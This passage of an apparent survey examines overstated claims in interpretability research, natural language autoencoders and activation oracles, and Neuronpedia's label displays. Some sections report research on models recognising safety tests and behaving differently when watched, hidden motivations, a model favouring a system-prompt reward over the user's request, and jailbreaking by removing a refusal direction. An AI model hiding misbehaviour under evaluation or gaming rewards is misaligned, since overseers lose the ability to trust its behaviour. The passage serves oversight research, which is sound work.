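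Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, which was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. Resampling the papers gave a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The average was 50% for papers that locate stored knowledge (only three papers), 45% for evaluations and benchmarks, 35% for applied work and 47% for the rest.

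The same shifts in wording recur. Some start from observation and rise by two levels:

- A probe can read a property from the activations, and the paper says that the model "encodes" it.
- An SAE feature is active on a topic, and the paper says that the model "represents" the topic.
- An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, concentrates on certain words, and the paper says that the head "performs" a task.

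Other claims start from an intervention and are worded one level too strongly. Researchers patch a set of components, see the output change and call the set "the circuit". They use "controls" for steering results, and they treat an ablation that damages a behaviour as proof that the component is "necessary" for it.

Joshi and colleagues also name two papers whose wording matches their evidence. One is about probes that monitor a product in use, and it makes claims such as "probes fail to generalise". The other evaluates SAEs and reports that they struggle to reach a baseline. The verbs in both papers mostly describe how well the method worked rather than what the model does inside.

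The interval around the 53.5% figure understates its uncertainty because it covers only the choice of papers, and the choice of annotator matters at least as much. When seven language models reclassified all 186 claims with the same codebook, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, had produced the original figure in an interactive session with human oversight and tools for searching papers. With a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 42% of claims, which is below the original interval.

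The seven models agreed on the level of a claim's wording with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on the level of the method was higher, at 0.66. All seven models gave the same level to the wording of only 34% of claims. The models have also learned from much of the same interpretability literature, so they may share mistakes that no measure of agreement would reveal.

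People checked only part of this work. They defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers, and set up a comparison of 43 claims with the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. This suggests that the claims were extracted fairly accurately, but it is weaker evidence of whether a human reader would find the wording too strong. The audit is good evidence that strong wording is common, though it only weakly supports any particular percentage.

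### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A paper can use a verb at the right level and still omit the conditions under which its claim holds. Lin and Liu (2026) call these conditions identification assumptions, a term from econometrics. Their paper, *Position*, is separate from the other paper of that title. Activation patching, for example, relies on at least three such assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not switch on a normally dormant pathway, and that the measured output captures the behaviour in question.

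Lin and Liu first had a single coder search the main text of ten well-known papers. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. Five papers presented a good metric score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would support it, and three more did so in part. The other two, which kept the score and the assumptions separate, were both critiques of existing methods.

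In the second audit, two human coders checked 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But they worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The result of 0 out of 30 therefore adds almost nothing to the earlier 0 out of 10.

The coders could judge from an abstract whether a paper offered a metric in place of an assumption. They counted 19 such papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a lenient one. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on patching illusions has made activation patching research more careful.

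Agreement was low on some items. Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the use of metrics in place of assumptions and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because papers that stated their assumptions clearly would be easier to code. That may be part of the explanation, but a vague coding rule or judging a whole paper by its abstract would produce the same disagreement.

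They propose a disclosure norm with five parts. A paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
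5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

The norm rests mainly on the logical point that a causal conclusion needs assumptions, so it does not depend on the exact counts. A single published dispute can illustrate the problems caused by omitting those assumptions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that the two could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

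Lan and colleagues built a small tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit contains certain kinds of evidence. One example explanation met eight of ten criteria, but it did not include a check with other random seeds or cover what happens when two components tie during pruning. A scorecard like this could fit beside a circuit diagram, but it records only whether the text mentions a check. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

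Some researchers think the field is too young for standards and early rules would discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines can start as drafts and change with experience. Lin and Liu concede that a required section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. The objection about exploration applies less to tools than to papers, because a tool can record which method produced a result without restricting what anyone tries.

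### Defences of the existing vocabulary

Researchers may mean something weaker than an outsider would take from their words. "The circuit" can mean the circuit that a paper found, without implying that it is the only one, and "encodes" often just means "can be read from". Joshi and colleagues accept this, and say that the rate they report should not be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of their example papers claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, which is stronger than its method supports, but several groups have since replicated its results.

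They also tested how many of the gaps the defence explains. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, and excluding those 12 reduced the rate to 47.0%. Explicit hedges made even less difference. The codebook treats "may encode" the same as "encodes", but the notes mention a hedge for only three of the 99 claims.

The paper's inconsistent use of "encodes" shows why counting is difficult. Its codebook lists the word as a third-level verb. Its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, and by that standard a probe result reported as "encodes" has no gap. In a worked example, the paper says that even a counterfactual result would not support "layer 5 encodes location". If specialists in causal language can't use the word consistently, a product user is unlikely to guess what it means.

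Another defence is that usefulness matters more than wording. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with recognising tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method was useful even though the researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

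Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the task but fail elsewhere. The post also raises the possibility that the vector may have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour itself, though it presents this as doubtful.

The two sides disagree about how much theory the field needs, but they would write similar captions. Google DeepMind considers a measured change in behaviour after steering better evidence than the statement that a feature's "dashboard suggests it represents eval awareness", and prefers a plain claim about an intervention. The post likewise defends the claim that a single direction mediates refusal because researchers can test its prediction that removing the direction will jailbreak the model.

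### What readers infer from cautious wording

Neither audit tested readers. The audits show that findings can be read more strongly, but there is no direct evidence that users of interpretability tools read them that way. The closest studies are of simpler displays, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction.

In *EUCA* (2021), some participants read the bars in such a display as causal. One person looking at a health prediction concluded that the biggest bars were the factors to act on. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) correctly understood a chart of how much a model relied on each input, but they also inferred whether an input had raised or lowered a particular prediction, which the chart did not show. Similarly, four participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) treated an input's current contribution as a sign of which way to change it. People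 also assumed that a trend for one applicant would hold for others. The third level does not allow this step from a single case to a general rule.

These people were not reading about activations, and a researcher who uses Neuronpedia every day may be more careful. But they filled in missing information even though the displays contained no overstated verbs, so choosing better verbs may not be enough.

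Readers can infer a cause from wording that states only a correlation. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman, Ullman and Goldwater (2023) showed people sentences about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben". In their third study, 47% of responses favoured a causal interpretation, although the 100 participants could answer that some other factor explained the link. The share was higher for phrases such as "associated with an increased risk of". It might be lower for a familiar subject, where readers have prior knowledge to draw on. In a display, "associated with" is therefore safer wording than "causes", but it does not replace an explicit statement such as "nobody has tested whether this affects the output".

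The type of chart can also affect how readily people infer a cause. *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019) showed people the same data on breakfast and students' grades in several formats. They found a causal interpretation more convincing with text or a bar graph than with a scatter plot, and the main reason seems to be that bars combine many cases into a few groups. A probe display with one bar for refused prompts and one for accepted prompts may therefore suggest a cause more strongly than a plot with a dot for every prompt.

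### Verbs for each level of evidence

Health journalism offers a precedent for matching verbs to evidence. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of wording in press releases, recommends cautious phrases such as "may cause" for most correlational results and direct ones for most experiments. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* used a seven-level scale of claim strength, but distinctions that fine would be wasted on readers. The paper cites earlier work in which readers did not reliably tell conditional, ambiguous and associative wording apart. In an interpretability display, "may cause" is also a poor choice for a correlation, because it suggests a cause that nobody has tested.

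Three sets of verbs are probably enough. The sets below are adapted from the lists in Joshi and colleagues' codebook, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

| Evidence | Permitted wording | Example caption | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: probes, records of when a feature is active | "is active on", "predicts", "can be read from" | "Refusal can be read from layer 12 with 92% accuracy." | "affects", "drives", "is used for" |
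| Intervention: patching, ablation, steering | "changed", "raised", "lowered", "was enough to produce" | "Adding this direction raised refusals from 10% to 70% on 200 test prompts." | "controls", "is necessary for", "is responsible for" |
| Counterfactual: a test of one particular run | "on this prompt, would have" | "On this prompt, the model would have refused if this activation had been different." | the same claim about other prompts |

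"Encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" are not permitted wordings at any level. Researchers can use these terms in a paper that defines them, but a caption has no room for definitions. "A circuit found with these settings" is almost as short as "the circuit" and would have been accurate for both of the Llama circuits that shared only three edges. Mental verbs such as "believes" are also excluded, for reasons beyond the level of evidence.

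Captions for interventions use the past tense to report an experiment, as in "raised refusals on 200 test prompts", because "raises refusals" sounds like a general law. The tool can choose the verbs automatically, since it already has a record of which method produced each result. If a page shows both a probe and a patching experiment, each needs its own caption, so that the weaker evidence is not described with a verb that only the stronger evidence supports.

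Many displays contain no verb, such as the "panic" node in an attribution graph. A fixed two-word prefix, as in "active on: panic", would show the level of evidence. An untested arrow could likewise be labeled "estimated influence".

A caption can use a permitted verb and still accompany a wrong explanation. For example, "Patching this direction changed the answer" is true even if the patch worked through a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use. Following Lin and Liu's norm, such captions could include a second line: "This explains the model's normal behaviour only if the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. This has not been tested."

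## Checks of machine-written descriptions of activations against known text

A designer can control the verbs in a caption when the tool fills in a template, but with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a language model writes the whole description, including the verbs. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 along with trained NLAs for several open models, which anyone can try on Neuronpedia. Part of each description concerns the text that the studied model was processing, so researchers can check that part against the text. The rest, which includes most of what an auditor wants to know, is harder to check.

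### How an NLA learns to describe activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which ends at the layer the activation came from, tries to reproduce the activation from the snippets alone.

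Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning): it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that led to a smaller error.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

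FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An NLA that always produced the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so converting activations to English and back lost 20% to 40% of the variation between them.

Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in this way, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read the text before each activation and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it had learned from the summaries. The clear, confident style of an NLA description comes largely from this first training, so the style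 doesn't indicate how much the verbaliser could extract from the activation.

### Why good reconstruction does not require true claims

The score measures how well an activation can be reconstructed from its description, not whether the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes between clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterise it. Its example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second adds nothing to the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

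*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released NLA by using its reconstructor to turn competing descriptions back into activations, then selecting the description whose activation was closest to the real one. The NLA's own description was selected over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, the original was selected only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is consistent with chance.

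The test assumes that the NLA's description is true, which is doubtful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the input text contradicted or did not support 93% of its claims. If many of the original claims were false, changing one of them would give the judge little to detect. The experiment is still good evidence that the reconstructor can identify an activation perfectly from a description without being a reliable judge of the description's details.

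Lek and colleagues also show that some true information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out north and south. The reconstructor has to give a single answer. For activations of length 1, its lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the error is 2 either way. Training has no reason to prefer the more informative description.

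A tool should not show the fraction of variance explained (FVE) next to a description as if it were an accuracy score. A caption such as "reconstruction: 0.7" needs a second line stating that the number does not measure whether the description is true.

### False claims about the input text

To measure false claims, or confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text of the kind used in training. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. It judged about 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage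 did not name.

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did worse in Lek and colleagues' tests, with 76% to 93% of claims unsupported or contradicted. "Unsupported" is a broader category than "false", and the judge was a different model, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. In one case the input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a single description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

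More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased with reconstruction quality (FVE). The two studies used different models and judges, so it remains unclear whether the rate stays flat or rises, but neither found the decline one might expect from better reconstruction.

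Changing the reward helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, including those that only rule out possibilities, such as "not north or south". This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and by 9 to 12 percentage points on two other models, but most claims were still unsupported.

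In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for true claims. Adding this reward for a short phase at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA rewarded throughout training offered a "likely university setting". The vague description would have a higher share of true claims, so a tool that reports this share should also report how specific the claims are.

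Their judge ignored claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. Such training may therefore make the checkable claims more accurate without improving the others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes showing the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for the others. That is a sensible default, but it assumes that claims about processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the text, and nobody has been able to test this assumption.

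### Repeated claims and repeated samples

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, recommends reading for themes rather than single claims. A display can support this by grouping similar claims and showing a count, such as "in 7 of 10 descriptions". The count is not the probability that a claim is true, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbaliser produced every description, so it can repeat the same mistake.

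Some true claims are also rare. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLA's description contained the word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so a page that showed the description of one token would usually miss it. If positions were independent, the descriptions of ten tokens would include the word at least once in about 78% to 96% of cases. Positions aren't independent, though, and Bazzani and Mossing found in a similar test that mentions of the secret word were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. The display should therefore rank claims by how often they are repeated but still show those that appear only once.

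Reconstruction quality is a poor substitute for these counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, and both patterns were noisy. A tool that coloured each sentence by its effect on reconstruction would therefore make many false sentences look reliable.

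The verbaliser's wording is also partly random, so two runs on the same activation give different descriptions. Showing three or more samples side by side would let a reader see that the theme stays the same while the names change. The published evidence is about repetition across tokens, so a tool should count repetition across samples separately.

### Does the model recognise a test?

An auditor may want to know whether a model that behaved well in a safety test had recognised the test. The transcript cannot settle this if the model never mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 "believed" it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had a grader model check the descriptions of the activations at those tokens for references to a test, and flagged the transcript if any description contained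 one. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

They then changed conditions in three ways that should affect whether the model recognises a test:

- *Tests and real use.* They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary traffic. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
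- *Steering.* They built a direction from prompts that told the model it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- *Realism.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise.

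These results show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this could be artificial wording or benchmark formatting, which would change in the same direction. Some flagged descriptions fit this explanation, such as one that referred to "swebench task format". The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the steering direction came from statements about testing. But it shows only that an NLA can detect the idea of a test after researchers have added it to the activations.

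The reported percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. The announcement reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If references to tests were independent across tokens, sampling 50 tokens per problem would produce that figure if about 0.6% of descriptions contained such a reference. Sampling 200 tokens would raise it to about 70%. Real references probably cluster, so the increase would be smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the figure is useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

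A low count of flagged transcripts can also mislead. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned the test in more transcripts than the NLA method flagged. The 50 tokens the method described mostly missed the passage where the model mentioned the test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not refer to it. A display should therefore read "no reference to a test in 50 of 4,000 tokens" rather than "not aware of the test".

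### Checks by steering

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a starving rabbit. The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They used the difference as a steering direction:

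Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding a scaled version of Δ at that one token changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" were about equally common, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model, but it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

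The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely. A further experiment avoids this problem. In the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction, and the model gave odd answers more often with it than with a random direction. The researchers take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that a representation of the instructions would produce the same result. The effect was also fragile, and the underlying behaviour did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

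These edits are interventions, so the caption can state their effect, as in "Editing 'rabbit' to 'mouse' changed the rhyme in about half of the runs." A tool could offer the same test for any clause in a description. If editing the clause barely changes the reconstructed activation, the tool would mark the clause as unverified. Otherwise, it would steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and show the outputs with and without steering.

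Other methods can also support a description. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was using an answer it had worked out earlier, and an attribution graph supported this. A link from the description to the graph would let an auditor see both.

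### Content and causes

A description that explains a behaviour should help someone predict what happens when the prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviours from real conversations. In one conversation, the open model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30.

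A separate model then had to predict which edits would change such behaviours, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools: an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the original NLA paper, so they probably gave the method a fair chance.

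NLAs have done better at revealing content. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. Working independently of Anthropic, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a word (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). An NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

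Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions contain information that a model does not report when asked. The small model Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model may learn nothing extra from the NLA on such questions. The display could show a text-only answer beside the description as a baseline, similar to the null baseline for a probe.

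### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is more convenient than an NLA for an auditor with a specific question. According to Anthropic, its training includes yes/no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the text before or after an activation. The prediction exercises create a problem called text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, without using anything else in the activation. Its answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, it gave made-up details in confident language. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of this to training questions whose answers could not be retrieved from the activations, and proposes training on questions about what a model will write later in its reasoning.

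An oracle's answer can depend on how the question is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. They also think an oracle's made-up claims are harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and swap the order of the two options in case the oracle favours the last one. A question with two options can also make the oracle choose one even if the activation contains no answer.

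An oracle's display should show the exact question, the answers to several rewordings, and the answers with the options in both orders. It should allow "no clear answer" when these disagree. It should also show the original model's answer when asked directly. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle flagged three statements about a film as doubtful, and two of them were among the model's three errors. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

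### Laying out a description by what can be checked

An NLA's paragraph mixes claims that need different checks, so a tool should separate the claims before displaying them. The table shows how this could work for the carrot couplet. The last claim and the count of continuations are invented.

| Claim in the description | Available check | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| The text is playful verse about a carrot | Input text | "Matches the input", with a link to the line |
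| The text contains "Wearing my white jacket" | Input text | "Not in the input" |
| The next line will be about a rabbit | Continuations by the same model | "8 of 10 continuations mention a rabbit" |
| The model wants to amuse the reader | None available | "Not tested" |

The tool should show predictions about the next words in their own row because it can check them by running the model several times. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model had planned the rhyme, since anyone who has read "carrot" might guess "rabbit". A steering result would be stronger evidence, and the tool could add it to the same row.

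The tool should keep the false quotation on the page, because removing it would make the remaining sentences look more reliable than the description they came from. The claim about amusing the reader should go in a separate field, with no tick or score nearby that users could mistake for support. A language model can sort the claims, but it will make mistakes, so each verdict should link to the words in the input that it is based on.

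An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A tool for long transcripts will therefore have to generate most descriptions on request. It should mark which tokens already have descriptions, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a passage that hasn't been checked for one where nothing was found.

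## What existing tools tell their users, and how practitioners read them

Public interpretability tools already show part of what a reader needs to judge a finding. The table below covers three kinds of display on Neuronpedia: pages for single features, attribution graphs, and a viewer for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. It shows a feature page as it stood on 13 May 2026 and the first screen of the NLA viewer on 23 June 2026. For graphs, it combines the interface as its developers documented it in November 2025 with the file format that Neuronpedia set for uploaded graphs in the second half of 2026. The table omits the Jacobian Lens, the Drift Calibrator and the ICA Lens, which the site had added by November 2026.

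| Information | Feature page | Attribution graph | NLA viewer, first screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Method and model under each label | No field in the graph file | "Explanation by activation verbalizer" |
| Date of the label | Absent | No field in the graph file | Absent |
| Label score | None on this page; some pages have one, with details after a click | No field in the graph file | Absent |
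| Layer | On the page | Required for every node | On the screen |
| Dataset | On the page | No field in the format for feature details | Absent |
| Null baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Unexplained remainder | Absent | Error nodes; summary scores through the site's programming interface | Absent |
| Intervention results | Absent; the site has a separate steering tool | Only after the user pins a node and clicks "Steer", for some models | Absent |

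The tools are fairly good at recording where a measurement came from, but much weaker at showing whether a label is right or whether the feature affects the model's output. Users can fill some of these gaps by testing new text or steering the model. The table records only what the tools offer, and users may not notice all of it.

Scores for explanations used to be more prominent. In 2023 OpenAI released a neuron viewer with machine-written explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, each with a score. Neuronpedia began that year with OpenAI's neuron data and code, and one of its labelling methods is still derived from OpenAI's. But the site now covers far more features, and only some of their labels have scores.

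### Three labels for one feature

The feature page in the table is for feature 5,646 in a dictionary of 16,384 for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Neuronpedia lists three labels for it: "phrases related to webpage elements and structures", "'page' or 'pages'" and "page variations and constructs". The words the feature promotes most include "Pages", "getPage" and "setPage".

The feature should be active on the sentence "She turned the page" if the second label is right, but probably not if the first is. A user could probably settle this in a few seconds by typing in the sentence, but the page doesn't point out that the labels conflict or give any reason to prefer one over another.

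The second and third labels come from the same method with two different Google labelling models. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes the method as relying more on the labelling model's intelligence than on detailed instructions. The labelling model is therefore an important part of a label's provenance, and the page does well to name it under each label. Visitors can also vote on labels and add their own, according to Neuronpedia's guide. Votes could help catch obvious errors, but they mostly measure how plausible a label looks to people who have seen the same examples.

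Other pages have less information. The page for a feature in Gemma 3 27B labelled "the concept of drift" names the dataset and the labelling model, but Neuronpedia shows "No Configuration Found" where the SAE's settings should be. The same message appears on a page whose feature Neuronpedia lists as active on 0.000% of tokens in 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each. If the percentage refers to those passages, the feature was active on at most about ten tokens, which rounds to 0.000%. Neuronpedia displays labels the same way whether they are based on ten tokens or thousands.

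The shared layout also hides differences in strength, because sorting tokens from highest to lowest makes any list look meaningful. The "page" feature promotes "Pages" with a value of 1.46. For another feature, Neuronpedia shows the label "nouns and concepts related to product features and specifications" above a list of promoted tokens that starts with a comma, "they" and a question mark, all at 0.07 or less. The two features come from different dictionaries, so readers can't compare their values directly, but a list of punctuation marks and pronouns doesn't support a label about product specifications.

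Screen space also affects how labels are worded. Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that older labels took up needed room in crowded attribution graphs. The site therefore adopted a method designed to produce very short labels, and made its results the default for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. For one feature, the new method replaced a 23-word description with "sounds".

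The new method also looks at the token after the one where a feature is strongest. An older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers", even with a capable labelling model. In the sampled passages, the next token was always "8", so the new label is "say 8". The new label is better because it describes what the feature seems to prepare the model to write. Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer passages, though he had not found a case. A reader who sees only "sounds" can't tell whether the 22 missing words were padding or a qualification.

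### How a label score is computed

In fuzzing, as described earlier, a language model uses the label to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature. The test on Neuronpedia has 200 passages: ten active ones from each of ten bands of strength, and 100 inactive ones. The score is

(TP/P + TN/N) / 2

where TP/P is the share of active passages that the model accepts and TN/N is the share of inactive ones that it rejects. A model that accepts 80 of the 100 active passages and rejects 90 of the 100 inactive ones gives the label a score of 85 out of 100. So does a model that accepts all the active passages and rejects only 70 of the inactive ones. The first label may be too narrow and the second too broad, so a page that showed both rates would be more useful than one that showed only their average.

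With 100 passages in each half, the 95% margin of error on the first of these scores is about 5 points either way, so small differences between labels are meaningless. The margin can also hide a serious mistake. If 5 of the 100 active passages for the "coffee" feature contain coffins and the scoring model rejects all five, the score falls by only 2.5 points, which is within the margin.

Broad labels score higher than they should because the inactive passages are random. If a feature responds only to the word "page", the label "phrases related to webpage elements" might still score well, because the scoring model can easily reject a passage about a parish council with "of" and "Tuesday" marked. A harder test would mark words such as "browser" and "website", which fit the broad label but don't activate the feature.

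Fuzzing may also underrate a label such as "say 8", because the label describes the next token but the scoring model has to judge the marked one. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring would suit such labels better.

In May 2026 Neuronpedia announced three experimental scoring methods that use an NLA. In two of them, the NLA describes the feature, and the score measures how similar that description is to the existing label. A high score means that the two texts are similar, which could happen because both contain the same mistake. The third method turns the label into an activation and compares it with the feature's direction, but its scores were almost always very bad, and Neuronpedia describes it as working poorly. Neuronpedia also acknowledges that the methods are unscientific. A score of 80 from one of these methods doesn't measure the same thing as a score of 80 from fuzzing, so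 the method's name should appear next to the number rather than behind a click.

### The graph interface

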